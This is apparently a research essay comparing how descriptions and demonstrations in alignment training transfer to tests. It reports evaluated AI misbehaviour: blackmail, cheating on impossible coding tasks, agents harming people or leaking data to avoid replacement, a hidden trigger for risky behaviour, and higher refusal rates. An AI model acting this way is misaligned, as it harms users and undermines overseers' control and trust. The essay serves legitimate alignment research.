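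The distant texts were the chats in which the assistant advises a user. In the published example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a threshold and suggests ways to respond faster while people keep control of the most serious decisions. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

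| Training texts | How the researchers produced the responses | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios | Kept only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios | Added ethical instructions | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios | Added ethical instructions | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | Added ethical instructions | Not given | 19% |
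| Advice to users | Added ethical instructions, then rewrote | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows differ by one step. After generating each advice response, Kutasov and colleagues had another instance of Claude rewrite it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. When they instead left out the step that improved the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%.

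Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the near scenarios. When responses had the ethical instructions but no rewriting, training on near texts gave far better results than training on distant ones (3% against 19%). Distance predicts this order, although the near set was probably about ten times as large. The experiment therefore shows that something else can outweigh distance, not that distance has no effect. It lacks a condition that combines near scenarios with rewritten responses.

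The order changed when Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader automated assessment covering many kinds of misbehaviour. The advice model did better on it than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The benefit of training on near scenarios therefore faded as the tests became less similar to them, as it had for OpenAI's stories. The advice chats may have kept their benefit because their responses were better, or because conversations with users were closer to the broader assessment.

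In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning tasks that consisted of harmful requests in chats. The users' messages stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools. Behaviour on the three temptation tests, which do involve tools, improved slightly but significantly faster. The tool descriptions brought the training inputs a little closer to the tests, but they also made the training more varied, and Kutasov and colleagues prefer that second explanation.

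### Constitution documents and fictional stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, in formats such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The researchers consider these texts extremely far from all their tests. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many portrayed ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models started from a base model and had little general chat training afterwards, so the 65% is not comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.

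Adding about 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories narrate the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, for example how it sets boundaries or handles self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether this matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

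Both companies used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and OpenAI's good stories also helped on that test, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that stories about AIs had little effect on distant tests. OpenAI's bad stories also did better than no stories, so part of the improvement on that test didn't come from the good example. Kutasov and colleagues compared their documents with no documents, not with stories about misbehaving AIs, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 65% to 19% came from the behaviour in the texts and how much from their subject.

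### Good behaviour learned in one domain

Another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), found wide transfer from a single subject. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health. The reward favoured traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. Compared with a model trained on ordinary data using the same amount of computation, the new model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points. It was significantly better on 14 tests and significantly worse on one.

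The largest change they highlight is on programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, where the score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. OpenAI's midtraining study included tasks of the same kind, but its stories about AIs made no consistent difference to agentic tests. A conversation about medicine is surely further in topic from impossible programming tasks than a story about an AI that hides a software flaw is.

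A control experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues shows that the choice of training conversations alone did not explain the model's gains. They trained one model on conversations from many domains and another on the same conversations, but with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. The original reward produced significant gains on seven of ten tests, while the helpfulness reward produced none. Both models saw the same user messages, so their training inputs were equally far from the tests. But in reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, and the reward determines which replies become more likely, so the two models learned different outputs from the same inputs.

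The model trained on many domains improved less on tests that were less like its training. Its score rose by 20 points on new examples of the trained traits, by an average of 9.1 points on 53 independently built tests, and by 3.6 points on the 16 of those that used real user data. Distance may explain this decline, but the tests' different scales and starting points could also explain it.

Some of the transfer may also reflect a general increase in caution. This model refused 23.9% of requests across the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%, and refusing more often could raise scores on tests at any distance. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only requests that neither model refused.

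### Explanations other than distance

The evidence is strongest for the quality of the responses. Rewriting the advice without changing the users' questions cut the rate of misaligned actions from 19% to about 1%. But the rewriting could have changed several aspects of quality, including the reasons given, the action recommended and the length. A useful follow-up would be to rewrite one copy of the advice only for clarity and another only to add reasons.

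Stated reasons probably explain much of the difference between the two sets of near scenarios, since the assistant behaved well in both. But they are not enough for wide transfer, because Tice and colleagues' documents also explain why the AI rejected the other option, and the documents' effect still faded in OpenAI's experiment. Those explanations may have been poorer than Kutasov and colleagues', since Tice and colleagues used mostly small or inexpensive models to write nearly 15 million documents, while Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft, rewrite and score theirs.

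The amount of text matters within one kind of material. Increasing the near scenarios from about 30 to 85 million tokens lowered the rate from 3% to 1%, and the blackmail rate was still falling when the constitution documents reached 350 million tokens. But amount can't explain why 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of near scenarios. It also can't explain why OpenAI's stories and Anthropic's documents had different results, since both companies used more than 300 million tokens.

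Later training may well explain the difference between the two companies' results. After midtraining, OpenAI's models practised mathematics and programming, which affected alignment on the distant tests more than the stories had. When Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to encourage harmless behaviour, the models that had already trained on their documents kept their advantage. Tice and colleagues used ordinary chat finetuning and preference training. With a system prompt that asked for good behaviour, their model chose the bad option 9% of the time if it had trained on good stories and 34% if it hadn't.

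Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the later training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules when assigning crews. They then finetuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter and the lowest price favoured different crews in the test, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing only 164 of the finetuning examples to favour the cheaper crew cut this to 13%, although the model could still recite and endorse the charter.

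A distance account would predict this result, because the 164 examples had almost the same form as the test and the documents did not. But the examples were also demonstrations and came last in training, so distance is only one of three possible causes. A further experiment, on another model, is harder to explain by distance. The documents raised charter-following by 34% when Baines and colleagues finetuned on example assignments, but by only 8% when they used reinforcement learning on the same task, even though the documents and the test were the same in both cases.

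A model's existing associations also affect how training generalises. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to stop it from leading to wider misbehaviour. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught them to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably steer later generalisation by adding new associations, but do not easily override old ones. Of the three measures, only influence computed before finetuning might detect these existing associations.

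### Replacing judgements of distance with measurements

In all three alignment studies, the researchers judged distance by eye. OpenAI compared formats and subjects, and Kutasov and colleagues pointed out that the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma in the advice chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues said their tests were clearly distinct from the training data on the surface, but may depend on some of the same underlying tendencies, such as honesty. Human judgement can miss small differences that change a model's behaviour. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

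Which measures are available depends mostly on what each developer has released.

| Training texts | Word overlap and embeddings | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' documents, used by OpenAI | Anyone can compute them, at least for the public tests | Anyone can estimate it on Tice and colleagues' public models, but only OpenAI on its own |
| Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, advice and documents | Anthropic can compute them, and others can approximate them by generating similar texts | Only Anthropic |
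| Jagadeesh and colleagues' conversations | OpenAI can compute them if it saved the model's replies | Only OpenAI, with gradients that take the reward into account |

The material from Tice and colleagues is the best place to start because their models, documents and questions are all public. For each of the 4,174 questions, a researcher could find the nearest documents and record how much the good stories changed the log-odds of the good option. Computing influence would also be manageable, since OpenAI's selection has about a seventh as many tokens as the sample that Ruis and colleagues scored on models of 7 billion parameters and more. The public models are too weak for agentic tasks, so the analysis would cover only the questions and simple chats.

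The graded account would gain support if the effect declined steadily with distance, and if article and textbook questions at the same distance changed by the same amount. The textbook questions improved as much as the article questions, so the account would be weaker if they turned out to be much further from the training text on every measure. If they turned out to be equally close, their improvement would not be evidence of long-range transfer.

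The next step would be to add OpenAI's chat and agentic tests. Because agentic prompts are long, the comparison should use a short summary of each situation and the decisive action. One of the published stories is about an AI that monitors code written by another AI, which sounds close to the test of collusion between agents. Distance would help explain the mixed agentic results if the tests on which good stories beat bad ones were the nearest to the stories and the long-document test were farther away.

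Some features of the tests could be mistaken for an effect of distance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a finetuned model's alignment scores from the activations that the test prompts produced before finetuning, so some prompts may be prone to bad answers whatever the training text. Li, Dai and colleagues found that in three of their four training sets, all in the form of advice or recommendations, test prompts nearer to the training text also tended to be more open-ended. A question with two fixed options is much less open-ended than a chat, so the analysis should include open-endedness as a separate predictor.

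For the Claude experiments, the most informative measurement would be the distance between the replies in the advice chats and the replies a well-behaved agent would write in the tests. The prompts in the chats look nothing like the tests, but the replies may be close. After training on the chats, the model's reasoning in the blackmail test focused on legitimate oversight, which is also a theme of the published advice. The researcher would need reference replies from people or from a model that had not trained on the advice, because training would itself make the model's reasoning more like the advice.

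If the rewritten advice were clearly closer to the reference replies than the unrewritten advice, output distance could explain the gap between 1% and 19%. If both were about equally close, a distance measure would have missed the change that mattered most. Anthropic could also run the missing condition by rewriting the responses to the near scenarios, ideally as part of a crossed design. The graded account predicts that, with 3 million tokens of each, the near scenarios would do better on the three temptation tests.

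The health experiment can test the graded account across subjects. If the account is right, gains should be larger on the tests closest to the health conversations, but with 19 tests a correlation must be about 0.46 or higher to be significant at the 5% level. The comparison should again use log-odds. The score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose by 26.4 points, while the score on a set of questions about the model's goals and values rose by only 4.3, from 94.0% to 98.3%. If the scores are treated as rates and converted to log-odds, the gains are almost equal, at 1.4 and 1.3.

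## What is lost when the labels are dropped

Developers can't tell from a distance score what kind of text to write, and the score leaves out several properties of training text that change what a model learns. But most of these properties are narrower than the split between descriptions and demonstrations, and researchers can record them separately.

### Deciding what to write

A developer who wants a model to refuse to blackmail people can choose between descriptions and demonstrations before writing any training text. Nobody can compute the text's distance from the tested behaviour until the text exists and someone has picked a test item, and nobody can pick a test item for a situation that no one has foreseen.

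Whether a model is trained on code or on examples can matter a great deal. Cook and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on 100 small programs together with examples of running them. They then trained it on the source code of new programs, without examples. Seeing a program's code once taught the model to run it about as well as up to 100 examples did. Code also helped when the examples were unbalanced. GPT-4o learned invented ciphers from examples that favoured certain letter shifts, and it was less accurate on other shifts. Training on the ciphers' code made its accuracy more even across shifts, and training on both code and examples worked best.

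Developers can aim for a distance, though, by drafting many texts, scoring them against sample test items and keeping those in the range they want. This doesn't help with unforeseen situations, but the labels alone don't help much either. A claim that descriptions will work in such situations extrapolates from tests at some distance from the training text, and a developer needs to know that distance to judge how far to trust the claim. The labels are also too coarse to guide writers. Cook and colleagues count both Python code and a plain-language account of the same program as declarative, but their models learned more from the code, with a smaller gap in larger models.

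Baines and colleagues tested the choice more directly. Their invented charter for assigning crews has seven clauses, and the finetuning examples covered only five. Without charter documents in its earlier training, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 19% of the time. With 190 million tokens of charter documents, it followed them 53% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents showed an AI applying the two clauses to a particular case. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with the same number of tokens of general description, the gain shrank in both models. They report the reduction as "a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean that the gain fell by those fractions or to them.

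A developer using the labels would conclude that the documents should include demonstrations. This is useful advice whatever the cause. But worked cases probably also resemble the test items more than general descriptions do, so distance could explain the result. Most conditions also had only one training run.

### The same material as documents and as chats

Format can matter even when the content stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues took several sets of documents about Claude's constitution. Some sets covered what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others covered what Claude tends or prefers to do. The researchers turned each document into a chat in which the assistant answers a user's question with a lightly reworded version of the document. They then trained a separate model on each version of each set.

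Every kind of document training did better than chat training on tests of factual recall and hallucination (making up facts). On open-ended questions, the difference was smaller, though documents still looked slightly better. Based on distance, we would probably have expected chat training to do better. The tests probably consisted of questions to the assistant, and if so, the chats were closer to them in format and about equally close in content.

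Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while chats mostly teach it how to use what it knows. A model trained on chats full of unfamiliar claims about Claude may learn that the assistant makes things up on this subject. The researchers say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

This is good evidence for recording a text's format, but weaker evidence for keeping the declarative and procedural labels. Both versions state the same facts about Claude, so someone who sorts by content would call them both descriptions and expect no difference.

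Format may also matter less for behaviour than for recall. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) compared documents about Gemini's good traits with chats in which the assistant displays those traits. The documents were much better at teaching Gemini 3 Flash to name the traits when asked questions such as "What are three important values?" But the first document-trained models could name the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Chat finetuning improved results on all of the safety tests, and the documents did so on most. The documents and chats differed in content as well as format, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

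In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models with better recall of the constitution did better on the blackmail test. However, the models also differed in how much constitution text they had trained on, and training on more of it could have improved both scores.

### Facts that models learn in one direction

Models often fail to learn the reverse of a fact they were trained on, which researchers call the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied it with 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For a second group, the training set included both orders. The test gave a description from the first group and scored four possible names.

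After Lampinen and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), it scored near zero on a test where guessing would give 25%. It always chose wrong names that it had learned in training to produce after a description. When they instead put the whole training set in the prompt, the model was right almost every time.

The change of order barely affects lexical measures. The reversed sentence, "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", has the same ten words as the original, so the Jaccard similarity is 1, and BM25 gives the original the same score as an exact copy of the reversed sentence. Even when Jaccard similarity is computed on pairs of adjacent words, it is 0.64, because the two sentences share 7 of 11 distinct pairs. Influence depends on word order, but computing it requires a trained model.

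The loss shows why the order matters. If $A$ is the name and $B$ is the description, the total loss on the original sentence is

$$-\ln p_\theta(A)-\ln p_\theta(\text{is }B\mid A)$$

The test depends on $p_\theta(A\mid B\text{ is})$, which does not appear in this loss. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training only on forward facts does not make the right answer to a reversed question more likely than the wrong ones.

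Changing what the model has to predict can remove much of the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) trained next-token models on each fact twice in a row, first with some words hidden and then in full. They computed the loss only on the full version, so the model sometimes had to work out the name from the description. They also trained models like BERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

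| Test set | Ordinary next-token training | Next-token training with hidden words | BERT-type training | Either method with hidden words, if the name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | Near 0 | 99.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | Near 0 | 16.7 | 60.2 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0 | 45.0 | 86.4 | 0 |

*Accuracy on reversed facts, in percent. In the first two sets, "name" means whichever item comes first in the original fact.*

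The training sets included both directions for many other facts, so the models had plenty of evidence that the relations were reversible. After ordinary training, they still failed on facts that appeared in only one direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the failures to the order in which facts are stated in training, not to a misunderstanding of inverse relations. Its models became almost equally accurate in both directions when trained on both orders.

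Distance measures can also fail to distinguish statements that follow logically from the training text from statements that don't. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues finetuned Gemini on 69 short arguments such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." It follows that all troff are yomp, but not that all yomp are troff. Both statements have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 with the argument, because each uses four of the argument's five distinct words and no others. Finetuning raised accuracy somewhat above chance, but putting the arguments in the prompt worked much better. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the finetuned model relied partly on associations between words, which give the right answer for only some forms of argument.

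*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that exchanging A and B in a sentence may produce a statement that the original doesn't support. For example, "eagles are birds" is true and "birds are eagles" is not, but their Jaccard similarity is 1 because they contain the same words.

These results count against undirected distance, but they don't support the labels either, because the celebrity sentences are descriptions in both orders, and so are the arguments and their conclusions. Neither distance nor the labels can explain why prompting worked better than finetuning, since the texts and the test questions were the same for both.

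A simple repair for reversals is to compare the test prompt with only the words that come before the answer in the training text. In the original sentence about Daphne Barrington, nothing comes before the name, so the overlap is zero, while in the reversed sentence every word before the name matches. Logical arguments have no equally simple repair. A language model could list the consequences of each training text for the researcher to score against the test, but this would make reversed facts look close again, even though models often fail to learn them.

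Lampinen and colleagues instead used such lists as training data. They had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the finetuning set. This brought accuracy on the celebrity test close to that of prompting.

They also found an exception to the reversal curse. When the facts belonged to a larger structure of 110 categories, spread over 2,200 documents, finetuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Other facts may help the model infer the answer. For instance, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may more easily infer that eagles are birds if it has also trained on "eagles have wings".

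### Texts that change the effect of other texts

A distance compares one training text with one test item, so it leaves out any effect that one training text has on what a model learns from another. If $P$ and $Q$ are two sets of training texts and $T$ is transfer, that effect is

$$T(P\cup Q)-T(P)-T(Q)$$

This is zero if the two sets contribute independently.

The clearest example is the cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where Li and colleagues trained two models on different documents and then on identical chats. The chats were equally far from each test item for both models, so their distance can't explain why one model came to favour affordable things and the other American things. Training on the documents alone had some effect, but training on documents and chats together had a larger one.

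Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test of whether an AI agent harms people or leaks data to avoid being replaced. The documents explained principles such as why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The chats were short and followed the same principles.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor these chats | 68 | 54 |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
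| Documents, then chats | 5 | 7 |

*Misaligned actions, in percent.*

Training on both the documents and the chats worked much better than training on either alone. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats to reach the same rate. But for Qwen3-32B, a large enough set of chats with written-out reasoning did about as well without the documents. Both approaches brought the rate so close to zero that the test could no longer measure a difference between them.

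Descriptions can also speed up later learning from demonstrations. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on questions and answers about three invented chatbots, one of which, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. They then finetuned the model in seven rounds on examples of this behaviour, without mentioning Axolotl. The share of words in the examples that began with vowels rose from 30–40% in the first round to more than 90% in the last. After four rounds, half the words in the model's own replies began with vowels. A copy not trained on the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach that level.

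The evidence is limited to one behaviour in one model, and GPT-4o mini showed no such effect. The comparison model had no finetuning before the seven rounds, so what the descriptions stated may not explain the whole difference. For example, training on the descriptions made GPT-4o's replies shorter. GPT-4o did identify itself as Axolotl more often at first, which suggests it connected the examples with the descriptions. But after the second round it identified itself as Axolotl less and less, even as its behaviour became more like Axolotl's.

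Cook and colleagues' result also depended on a combination. Training on the new programs' code alone had little or no effect, as did the first stage alone, but the two together brought accuracy to 37%. The new programs' code was just as close to the test with or without the first stage, but it was far more useful once the model had learned how code relates to behaviour.

The order of training can also matter, although reversing it would leave every distance between training text and tested behaviour unchanged. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer that people in his city speak Japanese. They found that models learn to draw such conclusions only if they train on facts before the facts' implications.

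Training on one set of texts sometimes weakens the effect of another. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then finetuned the models on examples that used four of the eight tested rules. As finetuning continued, the models followed the other four rules less often.

Other effects depend on the training set as a whole. Google DeepMind trained a model on chats in which the assistant asks the user to clarify a vague request. Each chat was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised biographies of invented people but could answer almost no new questions about them, even after more than a thousand exposures to each person's biography. It did better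 when the training text presented the same facts in varied ways.

The labels miss these effects too, because a label also belongs to a single text. They can still help researchers find such effects, since Li and colleagues and Imran and colleagues both found that descriptions changed what a model learned from demonstrations. Distance may help as well, if researchers also measure it between training texts. In the cheese experiment, the documents explained the same preferences that the chats expressed, so the two sets are probably close together. Researchers could write new documents that praise affordability without mentioning cheese, and then finetune on the same chats. If these documents affected how the model generalised less than the original ones did, the distance between documents and chats would partly explain the effect.

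### Whether models process the two kinds differently

The labels would be easier to defend if models learned from descriptions and demonstrations through different internal mechanisms. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence against such a difference in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model has to infer something that isn't stated in any single example. In one task, they trained it to choose the risky option in many scenarios, then asked about its attitude to risk. In another, they trained it on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, then asked it to describe the function.

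Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a method that keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. When they restricted LoRA to one layer, the vectors it added to the model's activations pointed in almost the same direction or in exactly opposite directions, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained a single vector to add to the activations instead. This worked as well as LoRA or better on three of the four kinds of task. On the fourth, which involved a hidden trigger for risky behaviour, both methods failed the test.

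One proposed explanation is that the model already represents concepts such as caution, and that finetuning pushes its activations toward them. If descriptions and demonstrations of caution both did this, they would change the model in the same way, and the labels would not mark an internal difference. But this experiment didn't compare descriptions with demonstrations. Most of its tasks trained the model on examples and tested it on descriptions, whereas the labels concern which kind of training text changes behaviour more widely.

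A direct test would train one vector on descriptions of a behaviour and another on demonstrations of it, then compare their effects on the same range of test items. Comparing only the vectors' directions could mislead, because when Wang and colleagues trained vectors for one function with different random seeds, the vectors had low cosine similarity.

Other studies have found internal differences that don't match the labels. Feng and colleagues distinguish the parts of a model that store a fact from the parts that retrieve it and work out its implications. They also found that facts learned in early layers generalise differently from facts learned in late layers. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse had very different internal representations, even in models that answered in both directions. Both orders would count as descriptions, so the difference falls within one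 label.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) also divides facts that would share a label, separating those a model can only recall from those that support further inferences. For example, it tests whether a model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris will also answer "crab" for Munich, as it might if it relied on what the two cities have in common. The best predictor of generalisation was whether a simple linear formula could read the relevant facts from the model's activations before finetuning, which worked better than checking whether the model could recall them. Neither a label nor a comparison of two texts would reveal this, because it is a property of the model.

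### Labels, distance or both

Researchers can use the labels alone, distance alone, or distance combined with a few features of each text. The evidence above supports four features. Researchers can code all four from the wording before training, which avoids the circularity of sorting texts by what the model learned from them.

| Training text | Format | Generality | Direction | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
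| "How can I treat an ear that's infected?", with advice | Chat | One condition | Question first | No |
| "If asked about an infected ear, the assistant gives advice" | Document | One condition | Question first | No |
| "The assistant gives advice if asked about an infected ear" | Document | One condition | Reply first | No |
| "If asked about any illness, the assistant gives advice, because delay can be harmful" | Document | All illnesses | Question first | Yes |

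The second and third texts contain exactly the same words and differ only in direction. Jaccard similarity and BM25 can't distinguish them, and both would count as descriptions. It is unknown whether direction matters as much for behaviour as it does for facts, so this would be a good pair to test first.

Generality and reasons need separate columns because they can have different effects. Li and colleagues trained models on three versions of a set of rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added more detailed subrules of about the same total length as the explanations. Both additions improved behaviour overall, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

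| Approach | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Planning what to write, or choosing between two complete training recipes | Can't show which property of the text made the difference |
| Distance only | Finding copies of test items, or ranking texts that share a format and direction | Misses effects of format, order and reasons |
| Distance with surface features | Explaining why one set of texts transferred further than another, or predicting results on new tests | Needs many more training runs |

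The labels are enough for a developer who only wants to know whether adding constitution documents to a particular set of chats improves a model, because the developer can train with and without the documents and compare the results. Someone removing leaked test questions from a training set needs only the distance. Testing a more general claim, such as that descriptions transfer further *because* they are descriptions, requires both labels and distance.

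The number of training runs grows quickly as features are added. With two values for each feature and both near and far texts, a full crossed design has $2^5=32$ cells, or 160 runs at five per cell. Researchers can still estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors from a carefully chosen half of the cells, as long as combinations of three or more have little effect. Those with a smaller budget could vary only the features most relevant to their test, such as direction for factual questions or reasons for ethical dilemmas, and hold the others fixed.

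The features describe each text separately, so they don't capture how texts affect each other. Researchers should therefore record what else the model trained on and in what order. If they suspect that one set of texts changes the effect of another, they need to train models on each set alone and on both together. If adding the original label improves the predictions of a regression that already includes distance and the four features, descriptions and demonstrations differ in some way that the other measurements missed.
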